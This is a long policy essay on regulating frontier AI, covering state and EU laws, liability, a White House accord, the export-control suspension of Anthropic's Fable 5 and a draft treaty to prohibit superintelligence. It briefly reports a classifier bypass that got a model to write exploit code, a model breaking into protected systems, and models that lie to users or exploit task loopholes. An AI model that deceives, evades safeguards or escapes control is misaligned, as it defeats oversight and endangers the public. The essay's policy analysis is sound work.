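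The main reply to the argument from delay is that some harms are permanent. Suppose an approval system slowed AI enough to cause 100,000 deaths a year, much more than the beta-blocker figure. With about eight billion people alive, the system would still prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it reduced the yearly chance of human extinction by more than one in 80,000. Anyone who gives even slight weight to Amodei's one-in-four estimate will think a useful review could reduce the risk by more than that.

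The calculation assumes that review reduces the chance. If reviewers can't recognise a dangerous model, people die because of the delay and no one is safer. Opponents are also right to ask for evidence that the danger is real. For ordinary harms, such as bad medical advice or fraud, their case against requiring prior approval seems strong. For superintelligence, their case depends on the risk being minute or the review being worthless, and the harm done by past delays in medicine can't settle either question.

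### The laws in force

Europe and three American states have laws written for frontier models. None requires a company to obtain permission before releasing one.

| Law | Who is covered | What the company must show | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act; the Commission has had enforcement powers over these models since 2 August 2026 | Models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and others that the Commission adds | Evaluations, risk assessment and mitigation, security, reports of serious incidents | The Commission can require restrictions, withdrawal or recall |
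| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Models above 10^26 FLOP; most duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million a year | A safety framework, a report with each new model, summaries of internal risks, incident reports | None; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California, with faster incident reports | No approval needed; fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
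| Illinois's SB 315, in force from January 2027, with audits from 2028 | As in California | As in California, with faster incident reports and a yearly independent audit | No approval needed; fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |

The EU's law is the strongest of these. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must then evaluate the model, partly by having testers try to make it misbehave, and reduce any "systemic" risks, meaning those large enough to affect the whole European market. The law states these duties broadly, and a voluntary code of practice fills in the details. Companies that sign the code send the Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks by the time they release the model.

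Since August the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to withdraw a model from the European market, but it would usually do so after people already had the model. The withdrawal would leave the model running elsewhere, and the Act largely does not cover research on models that have not reached the market. The Next Web reports that the enforcement team has 36 people.

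California's SB 53 relies on companies' own promises. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it identifies and manages catastrophic risks, and then to comply with it, which is easy if the framework is vague. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, but the summary can come out on the same day as the model.

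SB 53 goes further on internal deployment by requiring large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. If AI advanced rapidly inside one company, these summaries might be the only regular information any American official was entitled to. But the company would write them itself, and the risks could change a lot between summaries.

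The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Companies have 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if it threatens someone's life. As under Anthropic's framework, loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it kills or injures somebody. A breach like the one at Hugging Face would therefore probably qualify only if the model had deceived its own developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. The maximum fine of $1 million is also modest, at 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company with the full set of duties.

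New York's law follows California's fairly closely but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois also uses the 72-hour limit. Its main innovation is an annual audit, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Because the state laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to people in the state, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that they cover practically every major frontier developer in the world.

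Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the version that passed its first chamber, the company picks and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, although the company may forbid note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure, and assesses its internal controls. The company has to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Under this text, state officials who ask for the report also get it with redactions.

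An auditor of this kind checks whether the company has followed its plan, so it could truthfully report full compliance with an inadequate plan. The audit is still useful because companies under commercial pressure may well neglect their plans. It can also reveal that a company is hiding a risk or ignoring one it has identified. But if the company has honestly failed to notice a danger, the auditor will probably miss it too.

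There are also few qualified auditors. California tried to address this with two laws, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) explains that SB 813 requires a state agency to write criteria for designating independent evaluators, but does not require developers to hire one. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, with rules on independence and record-keeping, and from 1 January 2029 only registered auditors may carry out the audits it covers. This is a sensible order for building a profession if superintelligence is decades away, but on the AI Futures Project's forecasts, the automated coder might well arrive before registration becomes compulsory.

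### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) proposes a system between a disclosure law and a prior-approval requirement. Congress would pass a national law that adopts the common parts of the three state laws, requires yearly audits, and overrides state rules on the same risks. Once the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models, had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release.

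CAISI would test a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not "approve or block" the release. The company would publish the findings and its response before releasing the model. If CAISI missed its legal deadline, even for lack of staff or computers, the company could release the model without penalty. Certified outside assessors would also periodically examine companies' internal deployments and how far AI had begun to improve itself.

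Government evaluation before a model's public release has advantages over the state laws. Evaluators could use classified knowledge of weapons that no company has. A company that ignored a published warning would also find its decision very hard to defend if the warning proved correct. For a risk such as a moderately useful hacking tool, that might be enough.

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on the proposal from the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that the proposal is weakest against the most severe risks. A company can still release a model after a warning is published, and damages paid afterwards don't undo a catastrophe. The deadline makes this worse when evaluators are busy. If CAISI had the staff to test four models at once and six arrived, two could go on sale untested. Khan suggests that a missed deadline could lead to a limited extension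 instead. This small change to the rule would shift the burden of an understaffed agency from the public to the company.

Khan also worries that Congress could override the state laws in a day, while CAISI would need years to develop its methods, and that there might be no working rules in the meantime. The proposal does not define "critical safety incident". Khan notes that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, officials had still not settled which incidents it covered. She doubts that the country needs a new private industry of assessors to inspect about five companies. Government staff might do it sooner and would not depend on the companies for fees.

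OpenAI went somewhat further in September. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national rules and for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, though he doesn't say who would order a company to stop. He also wanted companies to notify outside organisations promptly when a model breaks through their security and gets into protected systems, which would cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face. The Next Web reported that OpenAI was also asking for compulsory alignment tests before deployment, but the compulsory test in Lehane's post is one OpenAI itself introduced before wider internal use of Astra, its flagship model.

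### Regulating the company

Several of these rules apply to the developer as a whole more than to any single model. Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan have argued for this approach. Bank supervision works in a similar way. Supervisors check whether a bank has enough capital and competent managers, and whether it knows what risks it is taking, but they don't approve each loan.

For AI, this avoids having to decide when an altered model counts as a new one. Much of the danger also depends on how the company behaves, including how well it protects the weights, whether anyone monitors the AI agents working on its research, and whether an engineer who finds a problem can delay a launch. An inspector who visits regularly could notice that internal systems were improving unusually fast, even if the company had no plans to sell them.

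However, it matters which companies the rules cover. A laboratory that raised billions from investors and sold nothing would fall below the revenue threshold in the state laws and so avoid most of their duties, even if it was trying to build superintelligence directly. Anthropic's alternative test, based on research spending, would cover it. Even a well-managed, careful company could also build a model that it didn't understand. Company-level rules are an effective way to find out what is happening, but they need a further rule about what to do when an inspector finds something alarming.

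### What liability can deter

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, which gives it a reason to prevent that harm. Its great advantage is that the government does not have to know in advance which precautions are best. For example, a $5 million safeguard that prevents a 1% chance of $2 billion in damage has an expected saving of $20 million, so a company that expects to pay for the damage will buy the safeguard without being told to.

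Liability gives a company less incentive to prevent damage when the damage could exceed what the company owns. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a company worth $500 billion is about to release a model with a 1% chance of causing $50 trillion in damage. The expected damage to the world is $500 billion, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion. A $20 billion safety programme that removed the risk entirely would save the world far more than it cost, but it would be a bad investment for the shareholders. If the model killed everyone, the company could not be held liable at all, because no courts would remain.

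Compulsory insurance would help with harms somewhat larger than a company could pay for itself. Insurers would inspect their clients and charge careless ones more, but they can't easily price a disaster that has never happened, and their assets are limited. When Congress wanted private nuclear power in the 1950s, it capped the industry's liability because insurers would not cover the worst accidents. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed that courts award punitive damages when an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. The company would then pay for part of the uninsurable risk while it was still in business. The proposal is clever, but it depends on a smaller accident happening first and a court recognising it as a warning.

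Even smaller cases can be hard to win. Someone suing for negligence usually has to show that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused the harm. If a criminal used the model, the company will blame the criminal. The EU's revised product liability rules, which cover software and apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, remove part of the difficulty. A victim has to show that the product was defective, but not that the maker was careless.

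American lawmakers have not agreed on how to handle liability. SB 315 doesn't let private citizens sue over violations. Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would protect a developer from liability for critical harms if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A merely negligent company would then pay nothing, which would remove the financial incentive to take care where the damage is greatest. OpenAI's blueprint opposes "blanket safe harbors" of this kind. Khan replies that this position is not yet a standard, because it leaves open how careful a company has to be and whether following the rules would count in its defence.

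### The White House Accord

The US government has so far preferred company promises over regulation. President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An independent auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls, and a committee of independent directors should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

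The Accord's design has two strengths. Its controls are meant to apply during training, before any sale, and the outside auditor has to assess whether they work, whereas the Illinois auditor mainly checks whether the company has complied. But the Accord creates no legal duties. A writer who used to negotiate binding security agreements for the US government complains, in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls. Their firmest promise is to meet regularly to set standards. The companies still have the same commercial reasons to keep testing more powerful systems.

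The White House announced a timetable on 3 December. CNA (2026) reports that the companies agreed to a 31 December deadline for forming their internal teams, hiring external auditors and announcing how they would introduce the controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet and review compliance by the same date. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) adds that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and that they stressed the need for auditing standards.

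The Accord's timetable is much faster than any statute's, with auditors due a year before Illinois requires them. Companies will therefore be hiring auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should measure. An auditor who finds that a model is out of control can tell the board, which can choose to stop the release, but the Accord gives nobody else the power to stop it.

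## Emergency and national-security powers

The federal government can stop the release of an AI model under laws written for weapons, sanctions and military supplies. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used one of these laws against two Anthropic models released three days earlier. Within hours, Anthropic had switched off both models worldwide.

The case for using emergency powers is strongest when a model has just turned out to be dangerous. Suppose an intelligence agency learns, a week after a release, that a foreign military is using the model to break into the control systems of power stations. Congress can't pass a law in a day, and the next audit may be months away. The agency may also be unable to publish what it knows without revealing how it found out. A cabinet secretary can act on the secret evidence that evening. If the warning proves false, the company loses some revenue and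 its customers use an older model for a while, whereas the damage may be permanent if the warning is true and officials wait for proof. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* makes this argument from an export lawyer's point of view, in which the cautious course is to stop the export first and judge the technical merits later.

The argument for using existing emergency powers gets stronger as AI becomes more capable, because officials may have less time to act. But it assumes that one of those powers fits the danger, and that officials will use it on the most dangerous model rather than on a company they dislike.

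### What the main powers allow

Export controls do not require a declared emergency. The Commerce Department administers them under a 2018 law, and they cover technology as well as goods. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Commerce can impose a control immediately by sending a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China.

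These controls fit AI models less well, because someone who sends a question to a model on a company's servers receives only an answer, not the model itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules, and that it said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. But people can work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, and the rules don't treat handing over that version as a deemed export. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks the government has a plausible argument that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, are themselves controlled technology. He is less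 sure about a ban on all foreign use. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members doubted whether existing law covered it.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, but only after declaring a national emergency. Sanctions on Russia under this law already cover some cloud services. The threat must come at least substantially from abroad, so the law would be a poor fit if an American company were losing control of its own system. IEEPA also exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's written answers.

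The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950, lets the president require companies to accept government orders for national defence and fill them first. It is mainly a way for the government to obtain things, and gives little basis for keeping a product off the market. An emergency power like this can be used to remove a safeguard as well as impose one. Anthropic would not let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth warned that his department might use the Act to compel the company to supply Claude without those restrictions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

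Hegseth instead designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. This lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its systems and its contractors' defence work, but doesn't stop the supplier from selling to anyone else. The California court overturned one designation on 27 August, finding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and that the law did not fit the company's conduct. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the first law requires sabotage or subversion by an adversary, while the second covers "any person" who may manipulate a product. The majority held that training restrictions into Claude was manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected in her dissent, quoted in MeriTalk's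 *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being branded a security threat. Anthropic has challenged the ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

### The order of 2 June 2026

While the Pentagon dispute was in court, the White House was working on a more general policy. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown security holes in major operating systems and browsers. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* describes reports that an early, unsigned draft order would have made government vetting compulsory. During the same period, Hassett talked about models being "proven safe" before release.

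By late May the draft was much milder, though it still allowed the government up to 90 days with a model. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had invited leading AI executives to the signing, but Trump called it off on 21 May. He signed a nearly identical text on 2 June. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) identifies two notable changes: the limit fell from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and the Secretary of Commerce was added to the list of officials to be consulted.

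Under the final text of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), security agencies develop classified tests of how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Participation is voluntary for developers, who may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners" and may work with officials to choose those partners.

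The tests measure only cyber capabilities. They would not cover a model that could help design a biological weapon, or that tended to evade its developer's control, if it were mediocre at hacking. This is partly because of who runs the tests. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* mentions reports that officials had pushed to keep the work with traditional security agencies instead of giving the central role to CAISI, a civilian body.

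A clear advantage of secret tests is that a developer can't train its model to do well or badly on them. But Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that secrecy also means a developer may not know in advance whether its model qualifies, and the public can't comment on the criteria. The law firm also expects that companies could come to feel they have to join a voluntary scheme.

The order rules out licensing only in a limited sense. It provides that nothing "in this section" authorises a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models. Another clause preserves every power agencies already have under other laws, including the power to require export licences.

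Officials had 60 days to design the voluntary framework and met the 1 August deadline. However, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On 3 August, an official confirmed that the framework was final and that industry representatives would discuss it at the White House the next day (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). It was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Outsiders therefore have no good way to judge whether it works.

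### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. The classifiers were very important because Anthropic considers the underlying model better at finding and exploiting security holes than all but the most skilled people.

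Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way round them. They got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report, and on 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring foreign nationals from both models. The ban applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

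According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company spent the next two weeks reviewing the report with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards. On 26 June the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

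The government and Anthropic have given different accounts of why this happened. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, publicly presented the government's case, which Rozenshtein summarises. Anthropic published its account on the night of the shutdown in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and expanded it later.

| Question | The government's side | Anthropic's side |
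|---|---|---|
| How serious was the bypass? | Grave: Sacks said it could make a cyber weapon operable | Minor: it revealed simple flaws that other public models could also find |
| What happened before the letter? | Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it refused | The government offered only verbal evidence, and the letter gave no details |
| Were the safeguards good enough? | No, since a trusted partner had got round them | Yes: thousands of hours of testing had found no general bypass, and CAISI thought them extraordinarily strong |
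| Why did the controls end? | Anthropic agreed to address security risks, cooperate on future releases and report malicious activity | The new classifier blocked the technique, and the company promised earlier access and joint research |

The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*, a digest of press reports, cites a White House official as saying that the NSA had reviewed Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model.

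The published evidence favors Anthropic's position on this bypass. Anthropic names eight other models that could write the same exploit code, including a small, cheap one of its own, and anyone with access to those models and to Amazon's report could check the claim. The government has published nothing comparable. But Anthropic had a large commercial interest in the answer, and the government's best evidence may be secret. Officials could also reasonably have worried about what else might get past the classifiers if one team had found a gap so soon after the launch. The Center for AI Safety argues that if Fable 5's safeguards were easy to break, the model's risks could be large enough to prompt government intervention in any other technology.

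### Speed, evidence and appeal

Anthropic shut off the models within hours of the directive, but the government took 18 days to withdraw a control that may have been unnecessary. The public had already been using Fable 5 for three days when the directive arrived. That delay would be short enough to limit the damage from a useful hacking tool, but it could be too long for a system capable of copying itself elsewhere.

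The worldwide shutdown was also partly an accident. The letter restricted only foreigners, but Anthropic couldn't identify them. Otherwise, it could have kept serving Americans, including American criminals. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to consider checking the nationality of AI users. Once they can do that reliably, a similar letter will leave the model available to much of the market.

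The letter also did not stop Anthropic's American staff from using the models or training better ones. If AI advanced rapidly inside one company, an export control would mainly remove foreign researchers from the project. Rozenshtein notes that some of them might be needed to fix the problem. None of the four powers clearly lets officials order an American company to stop a training run.

R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects more broadly that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, as there is for chips with serial numbers. The shutdown worked because Anthropic's servers were such a chokepoint, but the objection holds for models with published or stolen weights.

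The decision was hard to examine because the evidence was secret. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review found that the letter applied to foreigners from every country, although the rule it cited concerned military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, such as Russia and China. The letter did not explain what military-intelligence use the models made possible. Some people suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic again, partly because Hegseth was publicly delighted and officials reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. But later in June OpenAI delayed the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, so official concern apparently extended beyond Anthropic.

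Anthropic had no hearing before the order and no obvious way to appeal afterwards. The 2018 law exempts most export-control decisions from the statute under which companies usually challenge federal agencies. A court can still consider whether Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but not whether a decision was arbitrary, which is the more common complaint. The Next Web (2026) reports that one of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, sued in a Washington court on 23 June to cancel the directive, but the government withdrew the controls a week later. In practice Anthropic had to negotiate with the officials who had imposed the order.

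Customers bore much of the burden. Any business whose software sent requests automatically to Fable 5 had to find a replacement overnight, even if all its staff were American. The directive may also affect where researchers and investors go in the longer term. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), the AI critic Gary Marcus predicts that it will persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to return to China. If he is right, a measure meant to protect an American advantage would help China compete with the United States.

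### The charge of hidden licensing

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the result "a licensing system in disguise". *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) argues that companies will take part in voluntary tests because they have seen what may happen to those that displease the government. Nobody outside knows what made Fable 5 too dangerous or what made it safe enough. Londoño strongly opposes an FDA for AI but thinks this arrangement may be worse, because a regulator created by Congress would at least have to give reasons and allow appeals.

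The administration described its role in the language of a licensing authority. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that when the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. His letter to the company also recorded a promise to work with the government on the release of future models, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, which describes the letter seen by Reuters. Altman, whose company had just limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners, said he had no objection to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

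The reply is that officials who believed the model was dangerous had no better tool. No state law then in force allowed a recall, and the European Commission could not yet order one. Just Security concludes that Commerce may have no alternative to private, one-off directives unless the government considers broader safety rules.

This is a good reason for using an export control on 12 June. It doesn't explain why the government had published no standard by the end of the month, or why it never publicly answered Anthropic's claim about equally capable models. Officials can keep intelligence sources secret and still say what a company must do to get its product back. Londoño, Rozenshtein and Anthropic, who agree on little else here, all want Congress to write the rules. The main disagreement would then be over how much proof officials need before they act. For a system that might be superintelligent,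 they should probably need very little, provided the order is short and someone else reviews it quickly.

### Whether such powers lapse

Emergency powers in the United States often outlast the emergency. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and the president can renew it any number of times. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and it was still in force more than 45 years later. President Bush declared another in the week of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it lasted for more than two decades, although American airspace reopened within days. In 2025 more than 40 national emergencies were in force at once.

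Export controls are an odd example. The law behind them expired in August 2001, and President George W. Bush declared the expiry itself a national emergency. He and his successors then ran the whole system for 17 years using emergency powers under IEEPA in place of ordinary legislation, until Congress passed a replacement in 2018.

Many of these emergencies are sanctions programmes against hostile governments, and few members of Congress want to end them. Their age shows that the president's yearly renewal is a formality, though it doesn't prove abuse, and in some cases the threat remains. Congress originally gave itself the power to end an emergency without the president's consent, but a 1983 Supreme Court ruling made that power invalid. Congress must now pass a resolution, which the president can veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed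 the resolution. Congress did end the COVID-19 emergency in 2023, a month before President Biden had planned to end it.

The Fable 5 directive did not depend on a declared emergency, so it was not subject even to yearly renewal. It ended quickly because Anthropic was losing customers and the government risked shaking confidence in the American AI industry. A president who wanted to keep a model off the market for years would have had no such reason to hurry.

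A sunset clause would make an order expire on a fixed date, and it works best when someone other than the president has to agree to an extension. Senator Mike Lee's ARTICLE ONE Act, introduced in 2019, would have ended most new emergencies after 30 days unless Congress voted to continue them. The limit could be shorter for an order against a single AI model. A 14-day limit would have ended the Fable 5 directive on 26 June unless officials had justified an extension. But a dangerous model could return to the market if Congress is deadlocked. One solution is to let a judge extend the order for short periods if the government shows that the danger remains.

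Courts can do this only if they move much faster than they did in the supply-chain cases, which took six to seven months. The two courts also disagreed about when a company must be heard. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no urgency that justified acting before hearing Anthropic, while the appeals court accepted prompt notice and a chance to object afterwards. For a model that may be dangerous, a hearing afterwards makes more sense, but it should come within days. Congress would also have to remove the exemption that protects export-control decisions from ordinary review.

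Judges usually defer to the executive on national security, and few could assess a jailbreak. They are better at noticing when the government's stated reason is not its real one. The California judge observed that immediately after declaring Anthropic a threat, the Pentagon had kept seeking a contract with the company, telling it "we are very close here". Judges can also examine classified evidence in private, so the need for secrecy doesn't rule out review.

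Reports to Congress are the weakest of these limits, because members who receive secret information can't publish it and don't have to act on it. IEEPA already requires a report every six months, which is far too slow for AI. A confidential report within two or three days of an order would be more useful if it had to set out the evidence, explain why milder measures would not be enough, and state what the company must change for the order to end. The company should also be told what it must change.

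## A treaty to prohibit superintelligence

American emergency powers give officials no clear way to stop a training run at home and little power over a laboratory in China. A treaty could in principle address both problems. Its supporters want governments to forbid anyone, anywhere, from building superintelligence until people know how to control it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) have written a full draft, with thresholds and commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit whose leaders expect that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone.

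### The case for prohibition

If nobody can control a superintelligence, who built it matters much less than who owns a nuclear missile, which goes where its owner sends it. The country that won the race would then be the first to lose control of its system, and an American system that escaped its makers would be as dangerous to Americans as a Chinese one.

A release standard wouldn't help either, because a regulator can't require a safe system until somebody knows what one looks like. Developers train an AI model with an automated process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well. They don't write its goals into it, and nobody can tell from the numbers what those goals are. Scher and colleagues point out that developers still can't stop present models from lying to users or exploiting loopholes in their tasks, and these should be much easier problems than controlling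 a system smarter than its developers. A test at release may also come too late, since a sufficiently capable system could do damage while it is still inside the company.

One country can't solve the problem by holding back, either. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, somebody else would probably reach the same point within a couple of years. Company leaders use the same reasoning to justify carrying on. For example, Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race because it would happen without him. A treaty that covered everyone would remove this excuse.

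The argument that the builder's nationality doesn't matter is only as strong as the belief that superintelligence can't be controlled. Scher and colleagues say a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to justify a halt, and by the standards of nuclear safety it clearly would be. But a government that put the risk at 10% would also see a 90% chance that whoever built superintelligence first would gain an overwhelming advantage, in which case nationality would matter enormously. Such a government might sign the treaty and still be tempted to cheat, while a government that thought disaster nearly certain would have no reason to cheat.

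### The limits on training

Article I of the draft forbids members to develop or deploy superintelligence, or to attempt either. Nobody knows how much more progress it would take to create superintelligence, so members must also prevent work that "materially" advances towards it. In practice this would freeze the general capabilities of AI, if possible before any system could automate AI research. Articles II, IV and V set the numerical limits, with chips counted in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI.

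| Activity | Rule | Why the limit is set there |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden | It is below the level at which the drafters expected danger from 2025 methods, with some room for methods to improve |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, with more than 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden | Many large models are already public, so governments can't stop people using them, but can stop major upgrades |
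| Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring | Hobbyists would not reach 10^22 by accident, and models of that size have so far seemed harmless |
| Keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, together | Allowed only in a declared, monitored facility | Sixteen chips take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP but two years to reach 10^24 |

The ban on new training starts at a tenth of the EU's compute threshold, above which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risks and imposes extra duties on its developer. The ban would have prohibited the training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and was near the state of the art in August 2025. Arms treaties have set limits below existing levels before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

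The drafters wanted a margin because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability about threefold each year. At that rate, a model trained at the limit in December 2026 would match one trained with a little over 4 × 10^24 FLOP in August 2025, about what DeepSeek-R1 took. The draft's limit would therefore already allow new models roughly as good as some it was meant to exclude. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

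A company that wanted to train a model in the monitored range would have to report its code, data and planned compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve in writing, and the company could use only techniques on an approved list. The treaty's technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it saw something worrying. These rules resemble the licensing scheme in *Certified Safe*, but they start at a ten-thousandth of the compute. The technical body could also make exceptions, even above 10^24 FLOP, for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

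The draft's focus on training has dated more seriously than its numbers. It controls the training of new models much more tightly than the use of existing ones, because in August 2025 it was not obvious that existing models could speed up AI research very much. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project now estimates that AI makes engineers at the leading companies twice as fast. Scher and colleagues accept that once models can substantially automate AI development, governments would also have to control how people use them, which would be more invasive. A treaty signed in 2027 might need those controls from the start.

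### Chips and researchers

Article V gives members 120 days to find every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, and make sure it is in a declared facility. They would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models under inspection. Articles VI and VII add tracking of new chips from the factory onwards and continuous monitoring of how people use them. If inspectors could not tell what a set of chips was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. Scher and colleagues expect a data centre with 100,000 chips to be easy to find and one with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult, so their limit of 16 would be hard to enforce.

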